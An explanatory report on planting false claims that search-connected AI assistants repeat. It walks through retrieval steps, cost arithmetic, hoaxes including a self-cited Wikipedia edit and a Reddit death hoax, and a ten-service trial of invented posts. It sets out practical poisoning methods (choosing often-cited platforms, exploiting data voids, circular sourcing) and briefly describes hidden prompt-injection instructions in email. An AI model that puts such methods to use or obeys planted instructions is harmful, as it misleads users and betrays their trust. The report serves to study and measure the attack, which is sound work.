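# How cheaply attackers can plant content that search-connected AI assistants repeat

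## How a published page ends up in an assistant's answer

A search-connected assistant is a chatbot or AI search service that looks up pages on the live web before it answers. ChatGPT's search feature, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all work this way. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. RAG lets a model use information newer than its training. It also gives the people who wrote those documents some influence over the answer, and anyone with a website or a forum account can publish one.

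Planted text is published so that an assistant will find it and repeat its claim. The motive may be to spread a falsehood or to make money. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is marketers' term for writing and placing content so that AI answers cite or recommend it. Much GEO is honest, as when a company describes its own product accurately. The cost of planting a false claim depends on the steps between publication and answer.

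### The path of one question

In its guidance for website owners, Google gives the example of a person asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose someone has published a page recommending a weedkiller that does not exist.

Before anyone asks the question, the page has to enter a retrieval index, the searchable collection of documents from which a system fetches passages. Google shows a page in its AI features only if it is indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. In *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI asks site owners to allow its search crawler but does not guarantee placement. A new site with no visitors may not get indexed, and one experiment on site visibility has tested this.

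The assistant first rewrites the user's question as search queries, a step Google calls "query fan-out". For the lawn question, it might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" at the same time. ChatGPT may send narrower queries after the first results come back. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these hidden queries for 80 questions, asking each one 20 times under two fast settings of ChatGPT's web version. ChatGPT averaged between one and two queries per answer, and no recorded query matched the user's wording exactly. A slower "Thinking" setting, tested on fewer questions, averaged about 12 queries over three rounds of searching. Whoever writes the weedkiller page therefore cannot target one exact search phrase and has to write something that fits the topic.

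The searches return far more pages than the answer will cite. Across the settings that Jiang and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT retrieved between 19 and 74 main candidates per answer on average and cited six to eight pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked a small OpenAI model with web search 651 questions about home internet service. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 cited addresses came from the model's own searches, so a page had to be retrieved before it could be cited. Among the retrieved pages, the model cited higher-ranked ones much more often. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place, 12.2% of those in places 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

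Some of that slope could reflect better pages ranking higher. To check, Chen and Koudas showed the models the same eight sources in eight different orders. Position itself affected the OpenAI model, which cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. It apparently had no effect on Google's Gemini, which cited a given source in 57–59% of answers wherever it appeared.

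The candidate pages also change from run to run. When Jiang and colleagues put the same question to ChatGPT 20 times, 41–45% of the addresses it retrieved appeared in only one run, and fewer than 10% appeared in 14 or more. Someone who asks the lawn question once and sees the false weedkiller therefore learns very little about how often other people will see it.

The system then cuts the retrieved pages down to passages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes this step for three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. In one arrangement, the agent receives only the search engine's snippet, about 25 words, and a single planted sentence can make up a third of the text the model receives from that page. In the other, the agent fetches the whole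 page and trims it, so a planted sentence reaches the model only if it is in the text the agent keeps. Co-STORM keeps 1,000 words per turn of its research, STORM keeps 4,000, and OmniThink splits pages into pieces of roughly 1,000 characters and passes on the three that best match each section of its report.

Finally, the model writes one answer from the remaining passages and attaches links. It may recommend the weedkiller with or without a link to the page. It may also link to the page for a general remark about lawns without mentioning the weedkiller.

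Planted text differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in material it will read. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text telling its model Claude to forward the user's private messages. The weedkiller page contains no instructions, only an ordinary statement that is false, and a model that summarizes it is doing its normal job. On one benchmark that Anthropic reports, attackers who had 15 tries got an injection past Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.2% of cases and past its successor, Haiku 5.5, in 7.1%. Such progress does not carry over to planted text, because a model that ignored every hidden command could still repeat a false product recommendation.

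### The slower route through training

Planted text can also reach an answer through the model's training. Developers train a model on a dated copy of web text, called a training snapshot, to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model can then repeat a claim it learned from the snapshot without searching the web or providing a link.

OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot to gather pages for ChatGPT's search results and GPTBot to gather pages that may go into training. A site owner can allow one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so an attacker can get a planted page collected for both search and training without extra work.

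The training route takes months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists training data up to June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026. For the preceding model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026. Text published just before the cutoff therefore took two to four months to reach users, and text published just after it could not reach them through training until a later model. Developers also filter what they collect. Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification among its methods, and deduplication could make posting the same passage many times less effective. Deleting a page does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

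A search-connected assistant can draw on both its training and live search in the same answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four generative search engines, found evidence that the engines relied on their training for about one in nine health-related queries. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brand mentions ChatGPT introduced on its own had no cited page that named the brand. ChatGPT also wrote a brand into its search queries in 67% of cases when the model already associated that brand with the question, against 11% otherwise. This is a correlation, and well-known brands differ from obscure ones in many ways, but it suggests that text absorbed in training could later steer the live search.

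### What a single answer leaves out

A traditional results page shows about ten links, each with a site name, a title and a snippet. Someone researching the lawn question can see that nine sites discuss familiar products and one unfamiliar site recommends something else, and can open two pages to compare them. A synthesized answer puts the unfamiliar site's claim into the same prose as the claims from the other sites.

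Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, point out that the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence. In 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, 31.9% of the assistants' responses used language that invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap shows that answers commonly sound sourced without giving readers a source to inspect. It overstates the problem for search-connected assistants, because the collections include many chats without a web search and the saved records do not always preserve source links.

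Search-based answers also contain fewer signs of doubt. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". An OpenAI model used 40% fewer of them with web search than without it. Google's AI Overviews used 60% fewer than the OpenAI model without search, though that comparison mixes the effect of search with a change of model. The researchers did not test whether the answers sounded more certain than the pages they drew on.

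The links are still there, but few people follow them. Pew Research Center, in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one, and about 1% clicked a source inside the summary. Some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary, but the 1% figure does not depend on that comparison. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a small user study of nine assistants, also found that participants rarely hovered over references or clicked them.

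### Exposure, citation and repetition

Planted text can fail at several points, so a single "success rate" is ambiguous. Three rates keep the outcomes apart:

- **Exposure rate:** the share of runs in which the system fetches the planted text and shows it to the model.
- **Citation rate:** the share of answers that link to the planted page.
- **Repetition rate:** the share of answers whose own wording contains the planted claim, with or without a link.

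Exposure and repetition are related as follows:

Pr[repeated] = Pr[exposed] × Pr[repeated | exposed]

The last term is the probability of repetition in the runs where exposure occurred. The identity holds only if the claim never appears without exposure. If an assistant might have made the claim anyway, from training or from someone else's page, those cases have to be added. Researchers usually avoid this problem by planting a marker, an invented name, phrase or number whose later appearance they can trace. If the marker is the name of a made-up product, for example, the assistant has no other source for it.

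Zhang and colleagues simulated adding about 13 words to one frequently retrieved page per topic by altering the search results before they reached the agent, without changing the real web. Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs. Its report named the invented product or service in 50.6% of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every run where it received the text, so counting only citations would have made the attack look about twice as effective at spreading the claim.

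A rate conditional on exposure leaves out every run in which the attack failed at retrieval, and for an unknown page that may be nearly all of them. An attack with 90% repetition after exposure and 5% exposure succeeds in 4.5% of runs, while one with 30% repetition after exposure and 80% exposure succeeds in 24%. Ranking the two by their conditional rates gets the order wrong, and comparing the first attack's 90% with the second's 24% would be worse, because those rates have different denominators. The denominator can be unclear even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents cite the planted text in 38–51% of generated reports, but in their introduction they give the same range as the share of reports that mention the target, counting only runs with exposure.

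### What "cheap" can mean

Money spent on a domain name, hosting or a vendor is the easiest input to report. Labour is harder to measure because researchers seldom put a price on their own hours. Attackers can also pay others to do the work. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, paid a GEO vendor $14 for 13 public posts, or about $1.08 each including the writing. Waiting time matters most for claims tied to an event, such as an election, because text that takes a month to surface may be worthless. The number of pages matters because a method that needs forty posts costs more and is easier to notice than one that needs a single post.

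Of the things an attacker needs, prior access varies most between studies. In many laboratory attacks, the attacker can already write directly into the document collection. Zhang and colleagues consider this often unrealistic for private or curated collections, where getting that access might be the most expensive part of an attack. Liu and colleagues instead limited themselves to what a member of the public can do by registering accounts and posting by hand. The cost then depends on what the platform requires to open an account, how long it reviews a post, how many posts it allows and how likely it is to delete them.

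Attackers can reduce some of this work by using user-generated content (UGC), which means pages that ordinary account holders can add text to, such as Reddit threads or Wikipedia articles. An attacker who comments on a thread that assistants already retrieve does not have to get a new site indexed and ranked, though the comment has to survive moderation. How much this helps the attacker depends on the service. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the OpenAI model with search drew 0.1% of its citations from social platforms, and Google's AI Overviews drew 8.5%.

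The choice of question also affects cost. A data void is a question on which little or no reliable material exists online. Many pages explain how to fix a weedy lawn, but only one discusses whether the invented weedkiller is safe for dogs. Chen and Koudas found a similar contrast between obscure and well-known companies. When an answer cited an independent page that named a small software vendor, the odds that ChatGPT named the vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for large internet providers. Experiments with invented products or topics often create a data void deliberately. They help trace cause and effect, but their success rates should not be applied to questions that many reliable pages already answer.

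An invented example puts the rates and the money together. The $12 price echoes a real one-person test involving a board game, and the other figures are made up. Someone spends $12 on the weedkiller page, and people then ask assistants 100 relevant questions. Exposure is 40%, so the model sees the page in 40 runs. Repetition once exposed is 50%, so 20 answers recommend the product. The cost is $12 per 100 questions asked, or 60 cents per repeated claim:

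$12 ÷ (100 × 0.40 × 0.50) = $0.60

Using the conditional rate alone would give 50 repetitions at 24 cents each, understating the cost by a factor of 2.5. Two hours of work at $20 an hour would raise the actual cost per repetition to $2.60. The size of the audience matters even more, because the page costs the same however many people ask. Each repeated claim costs $6 if people ask 10 questions and about half a cent if they ask 10,000, provided that the page stays up and the rates hold.

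## One-person tests on live chatbots

The weedkiller is imaginary, but several people have published falsehoods on the open web and then asked live assistants about them. Most worked alone and spent almost nothing.

### A ranking of hot-dog eaters

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a made-up South Dakota championship. He listed some invented reporters below himself, along with some real ones who had agreed to appear. He wrote the article in 20 minutes. He already owned the site, which he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* doesn't get much traffic.

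Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all presenting the ranking as fact. Gemini copied the text almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. It may not have searched the web, or it may have searched and either missed the page or discounted it. Gizmodo also said Claude might have been slower.

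The result for Claude is weak evidence without a count of attempts. If Claude repeated the ranking in 30% of its answers, someone who asked three times would still have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

Some answers said the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his BBC article, which says that for a while afterwards the chatbots "seemed to take it more seriously". This is the closest the test came to an experiment, because Germain changed one thing and watched the effect. But answers vary from run to run anyway, and he gives only his impression, with no count of the answers.

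The 24-hour turnaround points to live search rather than training, despite the title of Schneier's post. Search can be even faster. Less than four hours after the post went up, a reader posted an answer from the chatbot Grok in the comments that called Germain's article deliberately fake and listed Schneier's blog among the outlets covering it. That blog is well known, and a new or obscure site might take much longer to appear.

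Germain wrote a second article, about traffic police who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. When he mentioned it on Scientific American's podcast, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, typed the topic into Google during the interview. The AI Overview drew on Germain's website and named two officers he had invented, one in Portland and one in Miami. This was only one search, but someone other than Germain ran it, and the invented names help trace the answer to his website. By then, the BBC had published the hot-dog story and the companies had told Germain they were working on the problem.

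### A failed copy and some corrected answers

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain by publishing an article that ranked herself first. Germain recalls that the assistant she asked (he could not remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT) still named him as champion. He thinks the main reason was that several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can reinforce it, at least against a rival false claim. A simpler explanation is that Germain's text had no competition when he planted it, while Notopoulos's did.

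Gizmodo later put similar questions to both services and got different answers. Google's AI Overview now responded that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After more prompting, it described a misinformation case without naming Germain. ChatGPT first gave a made-up list of likely champions, led by the journalist Kara Swisher, and labeled it hypothetical because no data existed. When pressed for real information, it named Germain, linked to his page and described the claim as not genuine reporting.

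Gizmodo took these answers as a sign that the companies had noticed the hoax. The companies may have intervened, but the answers could also have changed without them, because by then an assistant that searched for the topic would find several articles explaining the hoax as well as the original. An outsider cannot tell whether a company patched its assistant or the new articles filled the data void.

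The Kara Swisher list also shows that an assistant may name hot-dog champions without any planted text, which is why the invented details in Germain's article mattered.

### A championship with a Wikipedia citation

Ron Stoner tried to make a planted claim look as if two sources supported it. He chose 6 Nimmt!, a card game from 1994 that, as far as he knew, had no world championship. He bought a domain named after the game for about $12 and posted a press release, written by a language model, announcing that he had won the world title in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the championship to the game's Wikipedia article, citing his new site. He says this took about 20 minutes in total.

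He then asked several assistants who the world champion was. By his account, "multiple frontier LLMs" named him.

The method is circular sourcing. Stoner wrote both the Wikipedia paragraph and the press release it cites, which is the paragraph's only basis. A reader who doubts the paragraph can follow the citation to a site that confirms it in detail. A language model given both pages likewise has two sources that appear to agree. Nothing in the text shows that they have the same author, although the domain's registration date and the lack of other coverage would be clues.

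Stoner did not report a run without the Wikipedia edit, so it is unclear how much the edit helped. Germain needed only one page on a personal site, so the press release alone might have been enough. But a brand-new domain might have gone unnoticed without a link from Wikipedia. Testing this would take at least two invented championships, one with a Wikipedia paragraph and one without.

Stoner's figures also leave out waiting time. The edit dates from early 2025 and he published his account in 2026, but he does not say how soon after the edit an assistant first repeated the claim. At the $20 an hour used earlier for the weedkiller, 20 minutes of labour adds about $7, bringing the total to roughly $19.

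The edit lasted from early 2025 until Stoner wrote about it, then disappeared within minutes. Wikipedia's editors can evidently act fast once they know where to look, but few people read this article, and nobody had looked closely enough to remove the edit.

### Whether the championship entered training data

Stoner also argues that the false championship will end up in the weights of every frontier model trained after developers copied the page. He reasons that nearly every large training collection includes Wikipedia, so one edit could affect many models even if someone later reverted it.

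Stoner showed only that the paragraph was on Wikipedia long enough for a training snapshot from that period to contain it. The rest of his claim is conjecture, because developers' filters may have removed the paragraph, and a model does not reliably learn every sentence that appears once in its training data. He planted two documents, whereas in research he cites, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model.

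Stoner's test cannot show whether the answer came from training, because an assistant that searches the web could have found the championship on the live page. A better test would turn search off and ask two models the same question, one trained on text from before the edit and one on text from while it was up. If only the later model named Stoner, training would be the likely source. Suitable later models exist, including Claude Fable 5, but Stoner reports no such comparison.

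The test also gets harder with time because Stoner's account of the hoax is now on the web. A model trained on that account could connect his name with the championship without being trained on the Wikipedia paragraph. A tester would have to check whether the model presented the championship as real or as a known fabrication.

Stoner warns that agents look things up and then act on what they find, so someone who controls the page could steer the action. This is also an extrapolation, because his test involved chatbots answering a trivia question.

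### The rabies hoax

In June 2026, Reddit users got a false story about US Vice President JD Vance and President Trump into a search engine's AI answers. Their forum, r/poisonai, had existed since January and had about 45,000 members, who posted absurd claims in the hope that AI systems would absorb them. A favourite was that Vance had died of rabies. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством. ИИ-поисковики поверили в фейк* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that members wrote fake tributes, made fake screenshots and left comments pretending to discuss a real tragedy. In a later version of the story, Vance had bitten Trump, who also died.

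WKNA49, a site that looked like a local news outlet, then ran the story. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above search results, displayed an answer saying that Trump had died of rabies on June 7. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. A reader who glanced at the sources would have seen a familiar broadcaster's name beside a claim it had never made.

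Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, and traces its story to the Reddit posts. If so, the sourcing became circular without anyone arranging it. Stoner built his second source himself, but the Reddit users may have gained theirs when the site copied their posts. The site also fooled at least one journalist. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 "an official news channel" while explaining the AI's mistake.

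The reports differ on how the story reached DuckDuckGo's AI. Tom's Guide writes that the AI took its information from Reddit, but neither of the two links in its answer went to Reddit. The AI may have used the Reddit posts directly, or it may have used only WKNA49's copy of them. If it used only the copy, blocking Reddit as a source would not have prevented the error.

It is also unclear which language model wrote the answer. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on other companies' models, and Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists five of them, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and two small versions of GPT-5.4. The episode is therefore little evidence about any one model, and no evidence that ChatGPT or Claude, with their own search systems, would have given the same answer.

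Brave, another search engine with AI answers, also repeated the claim about Vance's death, according to Antipov. The other reports do not mention this. Brave replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth and that users should check sources themselves. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and that it had fixed the result. The answer still appeared to be corrected in August, when Gray (2026) returned to the story in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, but this does not show whether Search Assist would repeat another invented death.

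This hoax has no meaningful price. The participants paid nothing, but they gave their time. If 100 members had each spent five minutes on it, they would have worked more than eight hours in total, compared with 20 minutes for Germain or Stoner. They had also been posting false stories for months, most of which never made the news.

### Why the questions were easy

Germain and Stoner asked about things that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo noted that Google's record of search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists was a flat line, and Stoner guessed that there were perhaps ten meaningful sources on his question on the whole internet. An ordinary search engine would probably have listed the planted pages near the top too. But Germain points out that a reader who saw him ranked first on his own website might have suspected bias.

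The wording of the questions also helped. Asking who the 6 Nimmt! world champion is presupposes that there is one. To answer correctly, an assistant has to reject that premise even though the only page that fits the question confirms it.

As in the rabies story, a famous subject can have a data void around a specific claim. The web is full of reliable material about Donald Trump, but news organizations do not publish articles saying that the president has not died of rabies until someone claims that he has. A made-up event therefore creates a data void automatically, and for the first few days of a hoax, the only pages that closely match the question may be the false ones.

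Questions whose answers are easy to manipulate tend to have small audiences. Before Germain's article, almost nobody was asking which technology journalist could eat the most hot dogs, so hardly anyone would have seen the answer he planted in 20 minutes. A claim about a public figure's death has a far larger potential audience, but it also attracts corrections quickly. The commercially useful questions fall in between, such as which lawyer to hire in a particular town. Few pages address that question, and the people asking it may spend money based on the answer.

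None of these tests used a planted page that contradicted an established answer. Germain told Scientific American that AI should do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree. That is plausible, but he did not test it.

### What one success says about price

One success proves that an attack is possible and sets an upper limit on the least money and time it requires. Stoner got a false championship repeated for $12 and 20 minutes, so no more than that was needed for that question on those services at that time. Germain's test lowers the limit to 20 minutes of work for anyone who already has a suitable website.

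Failed attempts raise the average cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and a fraction *s* of attempts work, that average is *c* ÷ *s*. If, hypothetically, one in ten attempts like Stoner's worked, each success would take an average of $120 and more than three hours. The published tests don't provide an estimate of *s*, because people rarely write about failed attempts. Notopoulos's failure became known because she was a journalist publicly challenging another journalist's stunt.

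The tests also don't measure how often assistants repeat the claims that did get through. That would require asking each service the same question many times. Testers would also need to compare claims posted on different kinds of sites, and include invented claims that were never posted, to check that assistants don't produce them without having found them online. The counting would have to finish before anyone wrote about the results, because publicity changes what the assistants find.

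## A controlled trial of public posts across ten AI search services

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai collected much of the quantitative data that the one-person tests lacked. In March and April 2026, they recorded which websites ten AI search services cite and tried to post on many of those websites from new accounts. They then published invented claims and asked the services about them every day. The services were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao.

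### Which websites the services cite

The team wrote 120 questions, 30 each about products, current news, opinions and technical matters, and asked each service every question once. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's, with the other services in between.

Several Chinese services favoured their parent companies' websites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu domains, nearly 14 times the share those domains received on the other services. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to ByteDance domains. ChatGPT's top source, Wikipedia, received only 3.2% of its citations.

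Apart from a few close pairs, the services mostly cited different websites. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited domains, but the average pair shared only about seven of their top 20. An attacker who gets a post onto a website that one service cites often may therefore not reach the others.

Company researchers found the same contrast between Doubao and DeepSeek in a larger study. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 160,860 citations from the web and app versions of four Chinese services. The top domain accounted for 28.6% of citations in Doubao's app and about 5% on DeepSeek, compared with 13.6% and 3.1% in the Fudan data. The two teams asked different questions, and Zhen and colleagues found that the app and web versions of one service shared only about half of their source domains,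 so these percentages are not fixed properties of a service.

The pooled totals also lean heavily towards Grok, which supplied 36% of all the citations in the Fudan map. It gave 52 links per question, while Qwen gave fewer than seven. Of the domains the team singles out, Reddit had the most citations, 572, but only four services cited it. All ten services cited SMZDM, a Chinese shopping-advice website, for a total of 268 citations.

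### Who may post on those websites

On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a service's ten most-cited domains. This count covers whole domains, so it doesn't show how many of the cited pages came from ordinary users. YouTube lets anyone upload a video, for example, but the videos that Perplexity cites may come mostly from established channels.

Liu and colleagues tested what a newcomer can do by trying to open three accounts on each of 22 posting platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen of the 22 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Eighteen reviewed posts within minutes or showed no visible delay. GitHub and LinkedIn asked for an email address, and the team did not reach a limit on either.

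The exceptions include some of the most-cited websites. Reddit lets people sign up with an email address, but its communities require a record of approved activity and are strict about deleting posts. Yahoo publishes only content from media partners. Toutiao, a ByteDance news platform and Doubao's top source, requires more than 1,000 followers and a minimum readership. Sohu, a Chinese portal that the team used heavily in its trials, asks for real-name identification, which is little trouble for an honest researcher but could deter someone planning a fraud.

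The team calls the mismatch between posting rules and citations a "citation–governance gap". A platform checks whether a post breaks its rules. The company running the assistant decides whether to cite the post but doesn't control who can post. A post about an invented keyboard may follow a shopping forum's rules, and an assistant may still cite it when recommending the keyboard to a shopper.

### How the team traced its own posts

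A service may often cite a domain but ignore new posts there, which would make the domain useless to a newcomer. To test this, the team published its own articles and checked the services' answers for links to them and for markers from their text, which were invented names, report numbers and statistics. One set of markers was for the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a supposed spacecraft technique that a nonexistent institute said cut a fuel-tank problem by 94.7%.

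Before publishing the posts, the researchers asked all ten services about each invented topic and counted how many made at least one specific factual claim about it. They required the share to be below 5%, which with ten services means none. The check also guards against guessing, because a made-up definition would have failed it. For topics that people already discuss online, they applied the same test to the markers. They also looked for the markers with ordinary web searches.

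Two researchers judged possible paraphrases by hand and counted unresolved cases as no repetition. An answer that quoted an invented statistic and called it doubtful would still count as repetition, so the repetition rate does not measure how often a service presented a claim as true.

An outsider cannot see which pages a service fetched, so the trial could not measure how often the services fetched the articles. A service that never cited an article may have failed to find it, or found it but not cited it.

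### Twenty-seven articles in one week

The main trial covered three topics: the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. The team added an invented statistic to the programmer debate. For each service, the team chose the most-cited domain on which it could publish. Some choices overlapped, so there were nine posting platforms and 27 articles. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them to fit a template meant to attract citations, so the results apply to skilled rather than casual posts.

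Over the next seven days, the ten services gave 1,004 answers to the team's questions. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited at least one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker.

Both rates combine results from services that behave very differently. Seven of the nine posting platforms were Chinese, and the Chinese services rarely cite the English-language websites that ChatGPT and Google tend to cite. An attacker targeting one service would post mainly on the websites that service cites most, and might do better than the pooled 17.5%. The pooled figure also can't be used to estimate the rate for ChatGPT or Doubao alone.

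The researchers also calculated rates that start on the day a service first cited an article on the topic. These come out much higher:

| Topic | Services that cited it | Answers from first citation on | Citation rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

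The two percentages differ because they have different denominators. For each service and topic, the team dropped every answer given before the first citation, or all of the service's answers on that topic if it never cited it. This removes no citations but cuts the number of answers from 1,004 to 375, so the same 176 citations make up 17.5% of the full set and 47% of the reduced one.

Yuanbao is an extreme case because its 100% citation rate for the invented concept is based on five answers, or one day of questions. It evidently first cited the concept on the last day of the week. If the team had counted all seven days, the rate would have been 14%, or five citations in about 35 answers.

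Counting from the first citation shows how consistently a service cites a post after citing it once, but it leaves out most of the failures.

The table also makes the topics look more alike than they were, because it leaves out the seven services that never cited the opinion articles. The team does not break down the 1,004 answers by topic, but an even split would give about 335 each. On that assumption, services cited the articles in roughly 39% of all answers about the invented concept, 9% about the product and 5% about the opinion. The ratio between the concept and the opinion is then about eight to one, compared with a little over three to one in the table.

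The opinion result is the best evidence so far on questions that other pages already answer. People had written a great deal about AI and programming jobs, and only three answers on that topic contained markers. The invented keyboard also did poorly, even though nobody had heard of it. The product questions started from a shopper's possible needs, which many real keyboards meet. An invented product is easy to promote to people who ask for it by name, but most shoppers would not know the name.

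These explanations are plausible but untested. The trial had only one topic of each kind, and the topics differed in subject, competition and style of question at once. The researchers also excluded health, finance, politics and public safety on ethical grounds, so their rates do not cover the subjects where a planted falsehood could do the most harm.

### Links without the claim

Some services cited the concept articles but rarely or never repeated their distinctive content. Perplexity cited them in 13 of 35 answers and repeated a marker in none. Google's AI search cited them in 15 of 33 and repeated a marker in two. Doubao, by contrast, cited them in 30 of 35 and repeated a marker in 23.

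Many links in ordinary answers also contribute little. Zhen and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the citations in their Chinese sample never entered the body of the answer. Only 8.3% of the brands named in the cited pages appeared in the answers. This suggests that a product post will probably have little effect even when a service cites it, which is consistent with the keyboard's 4.7% repetition rate.

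A link can still help an attacker whose aim is to bring visitors to a page.

### Ten more invented topics

To check whether the Cactus Gravity Protocol was an unusually lucky choice, Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a television show, a theme park and a bookstore. For each topic, they published one post on each of three platforms. They asked each of ten services three questions about every topic daily for a week, collecting 2,100 answers.

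Services cited a post in 680 answers (32.4%) and repeated a marker in 604 (28.8%), counting every answer from the first day on. These rates are higher than the main trial's 17.5% and 7.5% partly because all ten topics were invented and the team used only the three platforms that had worked best before. The estimated 39% for the Cactus Gravity Protocol is a fairer comparison for the citation rate, and the new topics did slightly worse than that.

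Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker within two days. No service cited the tenth, a scented storage box, in any of 210 answers. The researchers concluded from the answers that the services had probably misread or rewritten the product's name. A poorly chosen name can therefore make an attack fail at the search stage.

Citation rates varied widely among the other topics. A photography project was cited in 58% of answers and a smart-home device in 22%. The team reports a confidence interval of 30.4–34.4% for the overall citation rate, but this treats the 2,100 answers as independent even though 210 of them concern the same three posts. Using the ten topics as the units instead gives an interval of roughly 21–44%, which is a better guide to how often another invented topic might be cited.

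DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either the main trial or the replication. This may be because its citations were the least concentrated of the ten services, so posts on a few popular platforms covered less of what it draws on. It may also screen out such posts. *DeepSeek更新模型了，还对外开放了搜索引擎* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek said on October 17, 2026, that its own search engine filters out GEO manipulation. That announcement came six months after the April trial and does not show what the company was filtering then.

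Other services may have changed too, so the rates describe only spring 2026. The team reported its findings to all ten services, and six acknowledged them, including ChatGPT, Google and Doubao.

### Delay and deletion

Doubao first cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol one day after publication, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. Qwen never cited it, though it cited both the opinion article and the keyboard article on the first day.

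By the tenth day, Doubao's answers to the five daily questions about the concept contained 34 citations to the team's articles, or about seven per answer. The links led to several well-known websites, so a reader would have seen more sources that seemed to confirm each other than the two Stoner arranged, although the same people wrote them all.

The team deleted all 27 articles after the measurements on day 11 and kept querying the services for four more days. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao still cited the deleted concept articles on every remaining day, and a few other services did so at low rates. Citations to the opinion articles had stopped by day 12. Oddly, Qwen stopped citing the keyboard articles after the deletion, while Yuanbao and Doubao began citing them. Stored copies or slow updates to the retrieval indexes could explain why services cited deleted articles.

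Content from a planted post can therefore remain in AI answers for a time after a moderator deletes the post, and a reader who follows the link may find that the page is gone. The four-day follow-up was too short to show how long the effect lasts.

### One good platform or many posts

An attacker can publish on a platform that the services already cite, or publish in bulk somewhere easier. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing but gave conflicting details. The researchers published one on a platform that the services often cited in the earlier map, and the other on a platform they rarely or never cited.

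The article on the often-cited platform appeared first in all five pairs. If the platform made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 32. The team then added posts on the rarely cited side until a service cited one or repeated a marker. This took at least 20 posts. In the worst case, no service cited any of the 40 posts on the team's self-hosted WordPress site within a week.

The one-person tests may have succeeded where the WordPress posts failed because Germain already owned his site and Stoner linked to his new domain from Wikipedia. The 40 ignored posts make it more likely that the Wikipedia edit mattered, though the topics and services were different. The posts may also have failed because search engines had not indexed the site, which a separate data-void experiment addresses.

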